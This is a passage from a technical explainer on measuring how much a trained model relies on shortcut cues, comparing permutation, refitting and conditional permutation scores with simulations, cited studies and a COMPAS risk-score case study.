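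The linear model is less accurate for the ordinary shuffles of G1 and G2, which score 2.64 and 2.57 instead of the predicted 2. An uneven split of weight between the two copies can't explain this, because it would raise one score and lower the other, and both are too high. The likely explanation is extrapolation. Shuffling G1 alone produces cases in which G1 and G2 disagree, and a model with a radial kernel drifts towards a constant prediction on such cases because they are almost absent from its training data. As a rough check, shrinking all the predictions on the shuffled cases by 46% would raise G1's ordinary score from 2 to 2.64, but its group-only score only from 6 to 6.3. The score for G3 also fits this explanation. It isn't inflated, and shuffling G3 creates no such conflicts because G3 is independent of the other groups. Au and colleagues did not test this explanation, so it remains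 a conjecture. A simple test would be to train a ridge regression on the same data. Ridge regression penalises large weights, which favours an almost equal split between near-identical inputs, so its score for G1 should be about 2.

### The case for refitting

Refitting a model without a whole group is called *leave-one-group-out* importance. In the simulation, a new model without G1 can use the same signal from G2, so its error does not rise. A new model without G3 has no other source for V, so its squared error rises by the variance of V, which is 1. Shuffling G3 raises the linear model's squared error by twice as much because it supplies a wrong value of V, while a model trained without G3 predicts the average.

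Hooker and Mentch recommend retraining because each model is then evaluated only on inputs that really occur. They accept that this gives correlated inputs less importance. For linear models, they show that removing an input raises the squared error by its squared coefficient times the part of its variance that the other inputs can't predict. In their ten-input simulation, removing x₁ would raise the squared error by 0.083 if x₁ were independent of x₂, but by only about 0.017 if their correlation were 0.9. Shuffling x₁ would raise the true function's squared error by 0.17 in both cases.

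Hooker and Mentch also give a practical example, using data on hourly bicycle rentals with 14 inputs. A random forest's usual permutation score ranked temperature as important, but when they shuffled temperature and trained a new forest on the shuffled data, temperature ranked as quite unimportant. The data also include how warm the weather feels, which probably makes up for the loss. They warn that somebody choosing inputs by the permutation score might keep temperature and discard the year, which is more useful when judged by retraining.

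The objection to unconditional permutation has gained support since then. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, call such methods flawed because of extrapolation errors. Cynthia Rudin co-wrote both this paper and the 2018 paper with Fisher and Dominici that generalised the permutation score to any model. Two of the new paper's three proposals are conditional forms of the test and a method that generates artificial stand-ins for the inputs. It does not propose refitting.

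If refitting without a suspect group hardly changes the loss, the group can be removed without losing accuracy. Au and colleagues point out that permutation can't show whether this is possible. They also built models by starting with no groups and adding the one that most improved accuracy at each step. Over 100 resamples, G1 came first 46 times and G2 54 times. G3 always came second, and reduced the squared error from about 1.2 to 0.2. Adding the remaining copy of U then improved accuracy by more than a tiny threshold in only 15 resamples.

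The main drawbacks of refitting are time and noise. Burk and colleagues note that it requires a second model, whereas permutation needs only the first. The extra training is manageable for a few groups in a table, but much less so for an image classifier that took weeks to train. Each new model also adds chance variation. For example, the score for a model trained only on G3 was 0.58, with a standard deviation of 1.01 across the ten splits.

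### Why refitting can miss a shortcut

The objection to refitting is that it tests a different model. Suppose an organisation has already deployed the support vector machine, and the process that produces G1 changes so that its values are no longer related to U. The deployed model's squared error would rise by about 2.6. Refitting would not have revealed this risk, because its score for G1 is zero. Au and colleagues suggest that refitting may be preferable for correlated groups because it is "not misleading in correlated settings". That is true if the tester wants to know whether the information is replaceable, but refitting would badly mislead a tester who wanted to know whether the deployed model uses G1.

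The same difference appears without any copies in the earlier example, where the cue agrees with the label in 95% of cases and the genuine feature agrees in 90%. A model that follows the cue loses 45 percentage points of accuracy when the tester shuffles the cue. A new model trained without the cue would follow the genuine feature and be right in 90% of cases, so refitting gives a loss of only 5 points. This small loss means that a replacement model without the shortcut would be nearly as accurate on ordinary cases, but it does not show that the existing model is safe.

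In *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025) describe the two quantities as "predictive sensitivity" and "model necessity", and favour neither. They derive formulas for both in linear models where all inputs are equally correlated. The shuffling score is again twice the variance of the input's contribution, while the refitting score shrinks to zero as the inputs become identical. For three inputs with coefficients of 1, variances of 1.5 and correlations of 0.83, the shuffling score is 3 and the refitting score is 0.36. The refitting formula rests partly on a conjecture about how the removed input's coefficient is redistributed among the remaining inputs, but simulations with 3 to 12 inputs matched the formula closely. Random forests followed the same trends less exactly.

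Other papers treat the low refitting score as a defect. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) calls it "correlation bias" and proposes a modified score that doesn't depend on the correlation but has wider confidence intervals. In a linear simulation in *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025), the refitting score of the one important input fell when its correlation with another input rose from 0.2 to 0.8. Whether this is a bias depends on the question, since a low score for a duplicated input is correct if the aim is to learn which inputs a new model needs.

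Refitting scores also depend on the learning method. In *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, Zhao and Williamson (2026) distinguish an input's importance to a fitted model from its population importance, which is how much worse the best possible predictor would do without it. They simulated 60 inputs, two of which mattered equally, and calculated a population importance of 0.071 for each of the two. To avoid retraining from scratch, they trained 500 small models on random subsets of the cases and inputs, then compared the average prediction of all the models with that of the models trained without the input. The estimates averaged 0.069 with logistic regression, which suited the data, but only 0.036 with a weak random forest. They consider both kinds of importance worth knowing, and prove that the two converge if the models with and without the input approach the best possible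 ones quickly enough.

A high score for shuffling G shows that the model uses G, and a low score for refitting without G shows that other inputs could replace it. Those inputs may be genuine evidence, in which case removing G repairs the model, or they may be more copies of the cue. In the simulation, a linear model trained without G1 would give G2 a weight of 2 instead of 1. Shuffling G2 would then raise the error by 8, so the new model would rely on U exactly as much as the old one did. A tester can look for such copies by checking whether the remaining inputs predict G among cases with the same label.

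Removing groups in pairs is another way to find copies. *iLOCO* (2025) compares how much the error rises when two inputs are removed together with how much it rises when each is removed separately. If two important inputs are copies, removing one barely raises the error, but removing both raises it a lot. For G1 and G2, the separate increases are about zero, and removing both should raise the error by 4, the variance of 2U. This works only if the tester removes all the copies at once, since a third copy would again keep the error from rising.

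The disagreement can be even sharper on real data. Au and colleagues trained random forests to predict the heat value of 129 fossil fuel samples from their humidity and two groups of light measurements. Shuffling the group from the ultraviolet and visible spectrum raised the squared error by 2.85, but training without it lowered the error by 2.14. The forests were using measurements that seem to have made their predictions worse, although with so few samples the improvement from removing them could be due to chance.

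### When groups share columns

Testers sometimes put the same input in more than one group. Zhao and Williamson simulated 800 inputs in 14 groups. The 120 inputs that mattered were all in the first three groups, some in all three and the rest in two.

Their method of training many small models now sampled whole groups, and it gave each of the three the same score, 0.080. Ordinary refitting gave scores between 0.052 and 0.054. The scores differ because groups 2 and 3 both share columns with group 1, so a model that lacks every input of group 1 can't contain either of the other groups. The method therefore removed all 120 useful inputs, whichever of the three groups it was testing. Ordinary refitting removed only the tested group's columns and kept the useful inputs that belonged only to the other two.

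Both methods correctly identified the three groups that mattered. The higher score is in one respect more useful for testing shortcuts, because it shows what happens when the whole signal disappears. However, it can't show which group is responsible.

### Correlation inside the group and group size

Au and colleagues also examined groups that don't overlap in content. In one simulation, three groups of ten inputs affected the outcome through the same formula, and a fourth had no effect. When the inputs inside every group were correlated at about 0.9, the first three groups were equally important and the fourth was unimportant by every score.

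They then weakened the correlation inside the second group, and more so inside the third. Both groups became less important by every score, although the formula was still the same for all three. In random forests, the permutation scores of the most weakly correlated group were on average less than half those of the most strongly correlated one. The drop was smaller for support vector machines, and refitting scores were less sensitive to the correlation than permutation scores. Au and colleagues reported this from 20 repetitions in their preprint and confirmed it with 500 in the published version.

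The forests' first splits suggest a reason. The first split in a decision tree has the most influence on its predictions, and the forests used each input in the strongly correlated group there more often than any input in the other groups, whether or not the correlated input appeared in the formula. The ten inputs in that group are nearly interchangeable, so any of them can supply the signal. Part of the drop may also come from the design, because the procedure that weakened the correlations made the third group's inputs vary about a sixth less than the first group's.

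These scores are wrong for somebody who wants to discover the formula, but they can still be right for an audit of a trained forest, since the forest may use the weakly correlated group less. A low score therefore isn't evidence that the group has little to do with the outcome.

Gregorutti and colleagues suggested dividing a group's score by its number of inputs, so that large groups don't rank higher merely because of their size. Au and colleagues tested this with a group of six inputs, two of which mattered, and a group of two inputs, one of which mattered. All three useful inputs had the same coefficient. The larger group's Shapley share was about 1.1 and the smaller group's about 0.55, as expected. Dividing by size changed the shares to 0.18 and 0.27, which reversed the ranking.

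This adjustment makes sense when each extra input costs money to collect. In a shortcut test it would be harmful, because anyone could make a model look less dependent on a cue by adding irrelevant columns to the group. Without the adjustment, adding columns that the model ignores doesn't change the score. A tester who is unsure whether a column carries the cue should therefore usually include it, unless it might also contain genuine evidence.

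### Adding up a group's contributions directly

With some models, a tester can measure a group's importance without shuffling or retraining. A generalized additive model predicts by adding up one curve per input, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of inputs, so each input's contribution to each prediction is visible. In *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features*, Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025) add up the contributions of a group's inputs for each case, then average the absolute value of that sum over the cases. Because every case keeps its real inputs, the method never produces an impossible combination of inputs. It also ran about ten times as fast as grouped permutation on several data sets.

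They tested it on a million simulated cases with one useful input and an exact copy of it. They used a type of additive model designed to split a shared signal evenly, and the group of two scored about twice as much as either input alone. Leaving a copy out of the group therefore understates the reliance less than it does in a shuffle scored by squared error. For the linear model of U and V, the method would give G1 a score of 0.8 and the two copies together 1.6, so a tester who listed only G1 would find half of the reliance, compared with a quarter using the shuffle.

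In a study of depressive symptoms in adolescents, Bosschieter and colleagues used data from 1,396 visits by 521 participants and sorted the inputs into nine groups. The most important group described life events and childhood trauma, although it contained only five of the twenty most important individual inputs. Here too, the full model used groups that added little accuracy. It gave each of the six lower-ranked groups a noticeable share of importance, but a model trained on only the top three was almost as accurate.

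Unlike joint permutation, the method works only for additive models, and it measures how much a group changes the predictions without checking them against the labels. A group could therefore score highly even if it made the predictions worse.

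## Shuffling only what the other inputs do not predict

If a tester shuffles G1 in the simulation with two near-identical groups and leaves G2 in place, the model receives cases in which the two groups disagree, which almost never happens in the real data. Conditional permutation avoids such conflicts by shuffling only the part of the cue group that the remaining inputs do not predict, so the altered cases still resemble real ones. But the score then measures how much the model loses without the information that only the cue group carries, and a model can depend heavily on a cue that carries very little such information.

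### A benchmark with ten blocks of inputs

Chamma, Thirion and Engemann (2023), in *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping*, built a conditional version of joint permutation and compared it with the unconditional one on simulated data. Each data set has 1,000 cases and 50 normally distributed inputs, in ten blocks of five. Inputs in the same block have a correlation of 0.8, and inputs in different blocks have a correlation of 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, depending on the version of the simulation. The outcome is noise plus a weighted sum of five inputs, one from each of the first five blocks, so only those blocks affect it. The weights are positive or negative, with sizes between 0.5 and 3.

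The test of one block works as follows.

1. Train the main model, and set aside test cases that it has not seen.
2. Train a second model, a random forest, to predict the block's five inputs from the other 45.
3. For each test case, subtract the predicted values from the real ones. The differences are the residuals, five per case.
4. Shuffle the residuals across the test cases with one shared permutation, so that each case receives all five residuals of another case.
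5. Add the new residuals to each case's own predicted values. The sums replace the block's real inputs.
6. Run the main model on the altered cases and subtract its original loss.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with fresh permutations and average the differences.
8. Divide the average by a measure of its uncertainty and convert the result to a p-value, the probability of a score at least this high if the block adds nothing.

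Suppose an input is 7 in a case where the other inputs predict 6, so the residual is 1. If the shuffle gives this residual to a case with a predicted value of 2, the input's new value in that case is 3. High values therefore still occur where the other inputs predict them.

Step 8 of the printed algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the scores across cases. The divisor has to be the standard error, which is that standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of cases, for the ratio to follow a standard normal curve in large samples, as Chamma and colleagues prove it does.

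The result also depends on the second model. If it predicts the block badly, the residuals still contain much of what the other inputs could have predicted, and the shuffle is closer to an unconditional one. If it overfits the test cases, the residuals are too small, which makes the score too small as well.

### False positives and power

Chamma and colleagues called a block important if its p-value was below 0.05, so a valid test should flag an irrelevant block in about 5% of runs. With a neural network as the main model, conditional shuffling kept to this rate at every correlation, while unconditional shuffling exceeded it when the correlation between blocks was high. Conditional shuffling with a random forest did better than unconditional shuffling with the network, but still exceeded 5% at the strongest correlations. The forest explained about 80% of the variance in the outcome, compared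 with 95% for the network.

Both kinds of shuffle did well on power, the share of relevant blocks that a test detects, and ranked relevant blocks above irrelevant ones about equally well. So in this benchmark, the advantage of conditional shuffling is in deciding whether a block matters at all. Some other measures ranked blocks less accurately when correlations were high. For a grouped form of Shapley shares, the AUROC for separating relevant from irrelevant blocks fell from about 0.95 at low correlations to 0.76 at high ones.

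The benchmark suits the conditional test in two ways. First, its inputs are normally distributed, so the residuals have the same spread whatever the values of the other inputs, as the procedure requires. Second, its correlations go no higher than 0.8. At that level, the 45 inputs outside a block predict about 80% of the variance of each input inside it, so a relevant block keeps about a fifth of its unconditional score, which is enough to detect with 1,000 cases. Chamma and colleagues describe correlations above 0.8 as a hard problem.

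The unconditional test's false positives may not be errors in an audit. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, worked out where these false positives come from in linear models. Suppose the outcome is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ has no effect on it but has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. A model trained on limited data might give x₁ a weight of 0.9 and x₂ a weight of 0.1. If both inputs have variance 1, shuffling x₂ unconditionally raises the squared error by 2 × 0.1 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.016. This increase doesn't shrink as the test set grows, so with enough cases the test will flag x₂ as important.

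As with the forest that split on an irrelevant input, this is a false positive about the outcome, but it correctly shows that the model uses x₂, which has a weight of 0.1. The conditional score averages zero despite that weight.

### Predicting age from brain scans and questionnaires

Chamma and colleagues also applied their method to 8,357 participants in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. A neural network predicted each person's age from 16 groups of inputs. Eleven groups came from brain scans, including one with 1,485 measurements of how activity in different regions varies together. The others covered topics such as lifestyle, education and mental health. At a strict threshold of 0.001, all but one of the brain groups were important. Lifestyle and education were also among the strongest groups, which suggests that they carry information about age that the scans lack. A network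 trained without the groups that failed the test predicted age about as well as the full network, with an average error of 2.9 years.

The brain group that failed was mean diffusivity, the rate at which water spreads through brain tissue, averaged over three perpendicular directions. The data also contained the rate in each direction as a separate group. Those three groups together determine mean diffusivity, so a conditional shuffle can barely change it. The low score shows that the network could do without mean diffusivity, but not whether the network used it.

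The procedure is slow with groups this large because the second model has to predict every input in a group from all the others. Chamma and colleagues added a layer to the network that condenses each group into a few linear summaries, and shuffled those summaries instead. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs, this halved the computing time without changing the results much. An auditor can use this faster method only if the developer trained the network with such a layer.

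### Matching, weighting and residuals

Fisher and colleagues describe three ways to estimate a conditional score, one of which is moving residuals. They define the score by imagining that pairs of cases with identical remaining inputs swap their cue groups. Their example is a model that predicts promotion from age and wealth. Older people tend to be wealthier, so swapping wealth only between people of the same age shows how much the model relies on information in wealth that age does not provide. If the cue group is independent of the remaining inputs, the conditional and unconditional scores are equal.

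Matching applies this definition directly: the tester exchanges cue groups only among cases with the same remaining inputs. Pairs from larger sets of matching cases need a lower weight, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of cases. A set of 10 cases contains 90 ordered pairs, while a set of 100 contains 9,900. Matching doesn't require a model of how the inputs depend on one another, but it does require exact matches to be common. They can be rare even with 20 yes-or-no inputs, which have more than a million possible combinations.

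Weighting uses every pair of cases, as an unconditional shuffle does, but counts each altered case according to how plausible it is. The weight is the probability of the cue group's values given the remaining inputs, divided by their overall probability. In the earlier example, the cue agrees with the label in 95% of cases and a genuine feature agrees in 90%. An altered case gets a weight of 1.72 if the cue and the feature agree, and 0.28 if they disagree. This reduces disagreements from 50% of the shuffled data to 14%, their share of the original data. Impossible combinations get a weight of zero. The tester has to know these probabilities or estimate them well, and estimating them is hard when the cue group has many columns.

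The residual method can handle continuous inputs and large numbers of inputs, but it assumes that the residuals have the same distribution whatever the remaining inputs are. This assumption fails, for example, when pregnancy is predicted from sex. If 10% of the women in a data set are pregnant, the predicted value is 0.1 for a woman and 0 for a man, so a pregnant woman has a residual of 0.9. If the shuffle gives that residual to a man, the model receives a pregnancy value of 0.9 for a man, which matching on sex would prevent.

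### Keeping shuffled residuals within the data's range

Residual shuffling can produce impossible values even when the inputs are continuous. Borgonovo and colleagues demonstrate this with two inputs that are uniform between 0 and 1 and have a correlation of 0.95. Unconditional shuffling scatters the points over the whole unit square, while residual shuffling keeps them near the diagonal but puts some outside the square, with values below 0 or above 1. These values arise because a case near the edge can receive a residual from a case in the middle, where a larger deviation still fits within the range.

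Their fix is to change the scale before shuffling. The tester converts each input to its percentile and then to the value at that percentile of a standard normal distribution. The tester makes the prediction and shuffles the residuals on this scale, then converts the results back. Each converted result is the value at some percentile of the original input, so none can fall outside the data's range. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the altered data have the same distribution as the real data if the inputs follow a Gaussian copula. The fix is less useful for yes-or-no inputs such as pregnancy, which have only two values to convert.

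They tried the method on the ten-input simulation, which meets the proof's condition because it draws x₁ and x₂ from a Gaussian copula. When the true function is used as the model, x₁ and x₂ each have a conditional score of 0.1667 if they are independent and 0.0332 if their correlation is 0.9. The estimated scores for linear models and neural networks came close to these values, but those for random forests varied more. Unconditional shuffling overrated the pair only in the forests, although Hooker and Mentch had earlier found the same problem in neural networks.

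Calling 0.0332 the correct score means ranking x₁ and x₂ below x₇, which scores about 0.04 although its coefficient is only 0.5 and its effect is half theirs. Only the irrelevant x₆ ranks below all three. In the conditional test, x₁ and x₂ each score low because the other predicts it. If the tester puts both in one group, nothing outside the group predicts them, and the conditional score equals the unconditional one, 0.63. Grouping therefore matters even more for a conditional test than for an unconditional one.

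Borgonovo and colleagues also give an example in which the unconditional score is unusable. They trained a linear regression with interaction terms to predict house values in Boston, measured in thousands of dollars. Unconditional shuffling made the share of land zoned for large plots the most important input, with a rise in squared error of about 220. The variance of the house values is only about 84, so the model did far worse on the shuffled data than if it had guessed the mean for every house. The interaction terms multiply inputs together, which produces extreme predictions for combinations that don't occur. With their conditional method, the rise was only 0.72. Random forests trained on the same data showed little difference between the two scores, probably because a forest can't predict a value outside the range it was trained on.

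The Boston example suggests comparing the distribution of a model's predictions before and after each shuffle. When Borgonovo and colleagues plotted these distributions for the regression, a long tail of implausible values appeared after the unconditional shuffle but not after the conditional one. A tester who finds such a tail knows that extrapolation contributes to a high unconditional score. The absence of a tail is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since a model can also extrapolate to ordinary-looking values.

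### How a model that uses a cue can look clean

In the Boston example, the conditional score is lower because it excludes absurd predictions, but it would also be lower for a model that never extrapolates badly. Suppose a linear model gives the cue a coefficient of 1, the cue has variance 1, and the model's errors are unrelated to its inputs. As before, an unconditional shuffle raises the squared error by twice the variance of the cue's contribution, which is 2.

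Let r be the correlation between the cue and the model's only other input. That input predicts a share r² of the cue's variance, and the residual has variance 1 − r². A conditional shuffle replaces only the residual, so the squared error rises by 2(1 − r²).

| Correlation between the cue and the other input | Unconditional score | Conditional score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.38 |
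| 0.99 | 2 | 0.04 |

Only the data differ between rows. A one-unit change in the cue always changes the model's prediction by one unit. With several other inputs, r² becomes the share of the cue's variance that they jointly predict, so the score can be close to zero even if no single input correlates strongly with the cue.

*Disentangled Feature Importance* shows that if the model is the best possible one under squared error, refitting without an input raises the loss by exactly half as much as a conditional shuffle does. In the third row of the table, refitting would therefore raise the loss by 0.19. A conditional shuffle gives nearly the same information as refitting without requiring a new version of the main model, and it can miss a shortcut for the same reason.

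In the classifier example with the 95% cue and the 90% feature, a conditional shuffle swaps the cue only between cases that have the same feature value.

| Cue | Genuine feature | Real cases | After unconditional shuffle | After conditional shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 85.5% | 45% | 77.4% |
| right | wrong | 9.5% | 5% | 1.4% |
| wrong | right | 4.5% | 45% | 12.6% |
| wrong | wrong | 0.5% | 5% | 8.6% |

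The cue and the feature still disagree in 14% of cases, as they did before the shuffle. A model that follows only the cue is now right in 78.8% of cases, so its conditional reliance is 0.16, compared with 0.45 for the unconditional test. If the feature agreed with the label in 99% of cases instead of 90%, the conditional score would be 0.02. The model would appear less dependent on the cue because the feature predicts the label better, even though the model ignores the feature.

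In the worst case, the conditional score is exactly zero even though the model uses only the cue. Suppose that the outcome is a genuine feature plus noise, and that the cue has a correlation of 0.9 with the feature and no other connection with the outcome. Suppose also that the cue and the feature both have variance 1, and that the model simply returns the cue. An unconditional shuffle then raises the model's squared error by 1.8. A conditional shuffle does not raise it, because the new cue values have the same relationship to the feature, and through it to the outcome, as the old ones did.

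The same property lets the test control false positives. If a group adds no information about the outcome beyond what the remaining inputs provide, a conditional shuffle leaves the joint distribution of inputs and outcome unchanged, so the expected score is zero for every model. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that ignores the group from one that depends on it completely.

A high conditional score is therefore stronger evidence than a low one. If the shuffle has kept the inputs realistic, a clearly positive score means that the model uses the cue group and that this affects its accuracy on cases like those it will be used on. A score near zero has at least two explanations, which the tester can partly separate by checking how well the remaining inputs predict the group. A low score is reassuring if they predict it poorly, but provides little evidence about the model if they predict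 it almost perfectly.

### Describing the model or describing the data

Researchers disagree about whether this shrinkage is a fault. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) propose as a minimal requirement that an input should score zero if and only if it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other inputs provide. Conditional permutation is designed to meet this requirement, but Shapley shares don't meet it. In one of the paper's simulations, an input that did not affect the outcome received a positive Shapley share because it had a correlation of 0.6 with the input that did.

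This requirement makes sense for scientific discovery, where false leads waste resources, and for deciding whether a new medical measurement is worth collecting alongside existing ones. Reyero Lobo and colleagues also expect training to filter out most inputs that add nothing, so that fitted models rely mainly on the informative ones. They report supporting experiments with several kinds of model. If this were always true, conditional and unconditional tests would usually identify the same inputs as ignored by a model. The false positives in the benchmark of Chamma and colleagues suggest that the filtering is incomplete when correlations are strong.

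Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, instead treat the fitted model as given and ask how each input affects its predictions. On this view, an input's score in a linear model should depend on its coefficient and its own variance, regardless of its correlation with other inputs. Zhu and Apley consider underestimation "just as concerning" as extrapolation, partly because correlations in the training data may not last, particularly if people later start to control the inputs separately. Hooker and Mentch were more worried about extrapolation.

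This last reason matters a lot for shortcut tests. Suppose that a photographer's studio puts a watermark on all its pictures of dogs and that its lighting and furniture make those pictures easy to recognise. The rest of each picture then predicts the watermark, so a conditional shuffle moves very few watermarks, and a classifier that depends on them appears not to. If the studio stops using watermarks, the classifier loses the signal it was using, even though the lighting and furniture stay the same. The unconditional score would have shown this dependence beforehand.

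If the studio keeps its watermark, the conditional score is the better guide to the classifier's accuracy on future pictures from the same sources. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about correlated inputs in general. For example, the number of rooms in a house and its floor area carry overlapping information. Whether a measure should lower their scores for this depends on whether the user wants each input's unique contribution or its usefulness as a predictor. A tester who suspects a shortcut usually wants to know what the fixed model does with the cue, so the unconditional score is the better choice unless it mostly reflects extrapolation.

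### Measures that try to avoid both problems

Several recent methods aim to avoid extrapolation without giving correlated inputs a score near zero. Zhu and Apley move one input slightly from its real value, record how much the prediction changes, and repeat this across the data. They then add up the changes along paths that stay close to real cases. The score is the variance of the resulting curves. For a linear model with a coefficient of 1 and an input of variance 1, the score is 1 however strongly that input correlates with the others, so a cue that other inputs predict keeps its full score. The method also doesn't require modeling how the inputs depend on one another, and it can run much faster than permutation.

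It is less suitable for a cue that occupies several columns, because it moves one input at a time. Each copy of the cue then gets only a small part of the score, as it does when a tester shuffles the copies separately. The choice of step also matters in such methods. Borgonovo and colleagues built two simpler scores from local changes and tried them on the ten-input simulation. One depended strongly on step size and gave the wrong ranking. The other gave x₁ and x₂ the same importance as x₃, x₄ and x₅, which matches their coefficients.

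*Disentangled Feature Importance* converts the inputs into new variables that are independent of one another, scores those variables, and passes each score back to the original inputs according to how closely they follow the new variables. If two inputs are identical, this method gives both of them the full importance of the signal they share, whereas conditional permutation gives both a score of zero, whatever their coefficients.

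The paper that presents the method mentions diagnosing proxies as one use. The method could show which inputs carry a suspect signal, but not which of them the model uses. If a function depends only on x₂, an identical input x₁ still gets the same score. In an audit of a fixed model, this is nearly the opposite of the error that conditional permutation makes. The scores also depend on how the analyst constructs the independent variables.

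Paillard and colleagues use another way to recover a signal that several inputs share, which is to test a tree of nested groups. They trained a classifier on brain scans to distinguish Alzheimer's disease from milder cognitive impairment. In these data, the left and right caudate, a pair of matching structures deep in the brain, have a correlation of 0.84. Neither was significant alone, because each predicts the other, but they were significant when tested as a group.

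This helps only if the tree contains a group that the inputs outside it don't predict well. A second study used electrical recordings of the scalp to tell whether people had their eyes open or closed. All 442 measurements had correlations above 0.9 with one another, and none was significant. Paillard and colleagues then added a rule that divides each group's score among its members. This identified 55 measurements, and a model that used only those kept 96% of the full model's performance. They have not yet proved that the rule controls false positives. A shortcut test often doesn't need the rule, since the score of the whole cue group already shows whether the model relies on the cue.

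### Conditioning on only some of the inputs

A tester can condition on some of the remaining inputs rather than all or none. Fisher and colleagues suggest conditioning, for instance, on those that seem to have a causal effect on the cue group. In the pregnancy example, exchanging pregnancy status only among people of the same sex avoids creating pregnant men. The shuffle still breaks the link between pregnancy and any inputs left out of the condition, such as a hormone level that nearly reveals it.

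The score can depend greatly on which inputs are conditioned on. Suppose that the cue in a linear model has a correlation of 0.3 with an input that limits which cue values are possible, and a correlation of 0.9 with a genuine feature. If the cue has a coefficient of 1 and the model's errors are again unrelated to its inputs, the unconditional score is 2. Conditioning only on the first input gives 2(1 − 0.09) = 1.82, and conditioning on both gives at most 0.38. Conditioning on the first input removes combinations that can't occur while keeping most of the score. Adding the genuine feature also removes most of the conflicts between cue and evidence, which are the cases where a model that follows the cue gives a different answer from one that follows the evidence.

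It therefore seems sensible for a shortcut test to condition on inputs that make some cue values impossible, but not on genuine evidence that is correlated with the cue mainly because both track the label. Other copies of the cue belong in the cue group, because conditioning on them would hold the cue in place and hide the model's reliance on it.

Partial conditioning brings back some extrapolation, because the altered cases can combine the cue with unusual values of the inputs the tester left out. It also requires the tester to judge which combinations are impossible and which are only rare. In the linear example, adding an input to the condition can lower the score but never raise it, so a developer could make a model appear not to rely on the cue by conditioning on enough inputs. The tester should therefore choose the conditioning inputs before seeing any scores and report them with the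 result.

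## Race and sex in the COMPAS risk score

The tests described so far require running the model on altered inputs. Outside researchers usually can't do this with a commercial model, because its owner keeps the program secret. A well-known example is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which courts, jails and prisons in the United States use to estimate how likely a person is to offend again. Its maker, Northpointe, is now called equivant.

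COMPAS does not receive a person's race, so the concern is that it receives proxies for race. It turns the answers to 137 questions into scores from 1 (lowest risk) to 10. Severson (2026), in *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, lists five inputs to the score for violent reoffending: history of violence, history of noncompliance, problems with work or education, current age, and age at first arrest. The weights are secret. The company equivant says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that its risk assessment has six inputs, because most of the 137 questions assess needs rather than risk. But some inputs summarize many answers. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, count up to 26 questions behind the violence score.

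The public dispute began when *Machine Bias*, an article by Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) for the news organisation ProPublica, described the software as biased against Black people. The evidence, set out in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, came from Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low score. The company equivant objected in its *Response to ProPublica* that such comparisons ignore the different rates at which the two groups reoffend. The comparisons also can't show whether COMPAS relies on race or its proxies, because the two groups differ in age and criminal record too.

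### Model class reliance

Fisher and colleagues had the COMPAS scores of Broward County defendants but not the program that produced them, so they trained models to predict the scores from public records and shuffled those models' inputs. Because the models were trained to predict the COMPAS score, not whether the person reoffended, a high reliance on race would mean that race helps to reproduce the score.

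One such model would not be enough, because equally accurate models can rely on race to very different degrees, as in the earlier simulation with two near-identical groups. Fisher and colleagues deal with this by looking for the lowest and highest reliance among all the models that predict nearly as well as a reference model. They call this range *model class reliance*, and the set of near-equally good models a *Rashomon set*, after the 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. With F for the class of models under consideration and ε for the tolerated extra loss, the set is

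$$R(\varepsilon) = \{\, f \in F : E\,L(f) \le E\,L(f_{\text{ref}}) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

If the top of the range is low, no good model in the class relies much on the group of inputs. If the bottom is high, every good model must rely on it heavily. If the range is wide, accuracy alone doesn't determine how much a model relies on the group.

The analysis had five steps.

1. Fisher and colleagues kept the 3,373 defendants whose recorded race was African-American or Caucasian, and took the COMPAS violence score as the outcome.
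2. They divided five inputs into two groups. Race and sex formed the "inadmissible" group. Age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony formed the "admissible" group.
3. They used 500 defendants to choose the class of models and train the reference model. Every model in the class predicts a score by comparing a defendant with those 500 people and adding up the similarities, each with its own weight. A cap on the weights limits how irregular the predictions can be.
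4. They set ε at 10% of the squared error that they measured by cross-validation on the 500.
5. On the other 2,873 defendants, they calculated the reference model's reliance on each group and searched for the lowest and highest reliance among the near-equally good models.

The class contains infinitely many models, so the search can't try them one by one. It instead finds the model that minimizes the loss after shuffling plus γ times the loss before. If that minimum is m, any model whose loss before shuffling is e must have a loss ratio of at least m/e − γ. Other values of γ give tighter limits, and a similar calculation gives an upper limit on the ratio.

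### What the ratios mean

Fisher and colleagues report reliance as a loss ratio, in which 1 means no reliance.

| Measure | Race and sex | Age, prior offences and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Range over near-equally good models | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95% bootstrap interval for the range | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |
| Refitting without the group | 0.94 | 1.87 |

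A ratio of 1.56 means that shuffling race and sex raises the squared error by 56%. This is the top of the range, so shuffling raises the error by at most 56% for any model in the class that predicts the COMPAS score about as well as the reference model. The bottom of the range, 1.00, means that the data are also compatible with a good model that ignores race and sex.

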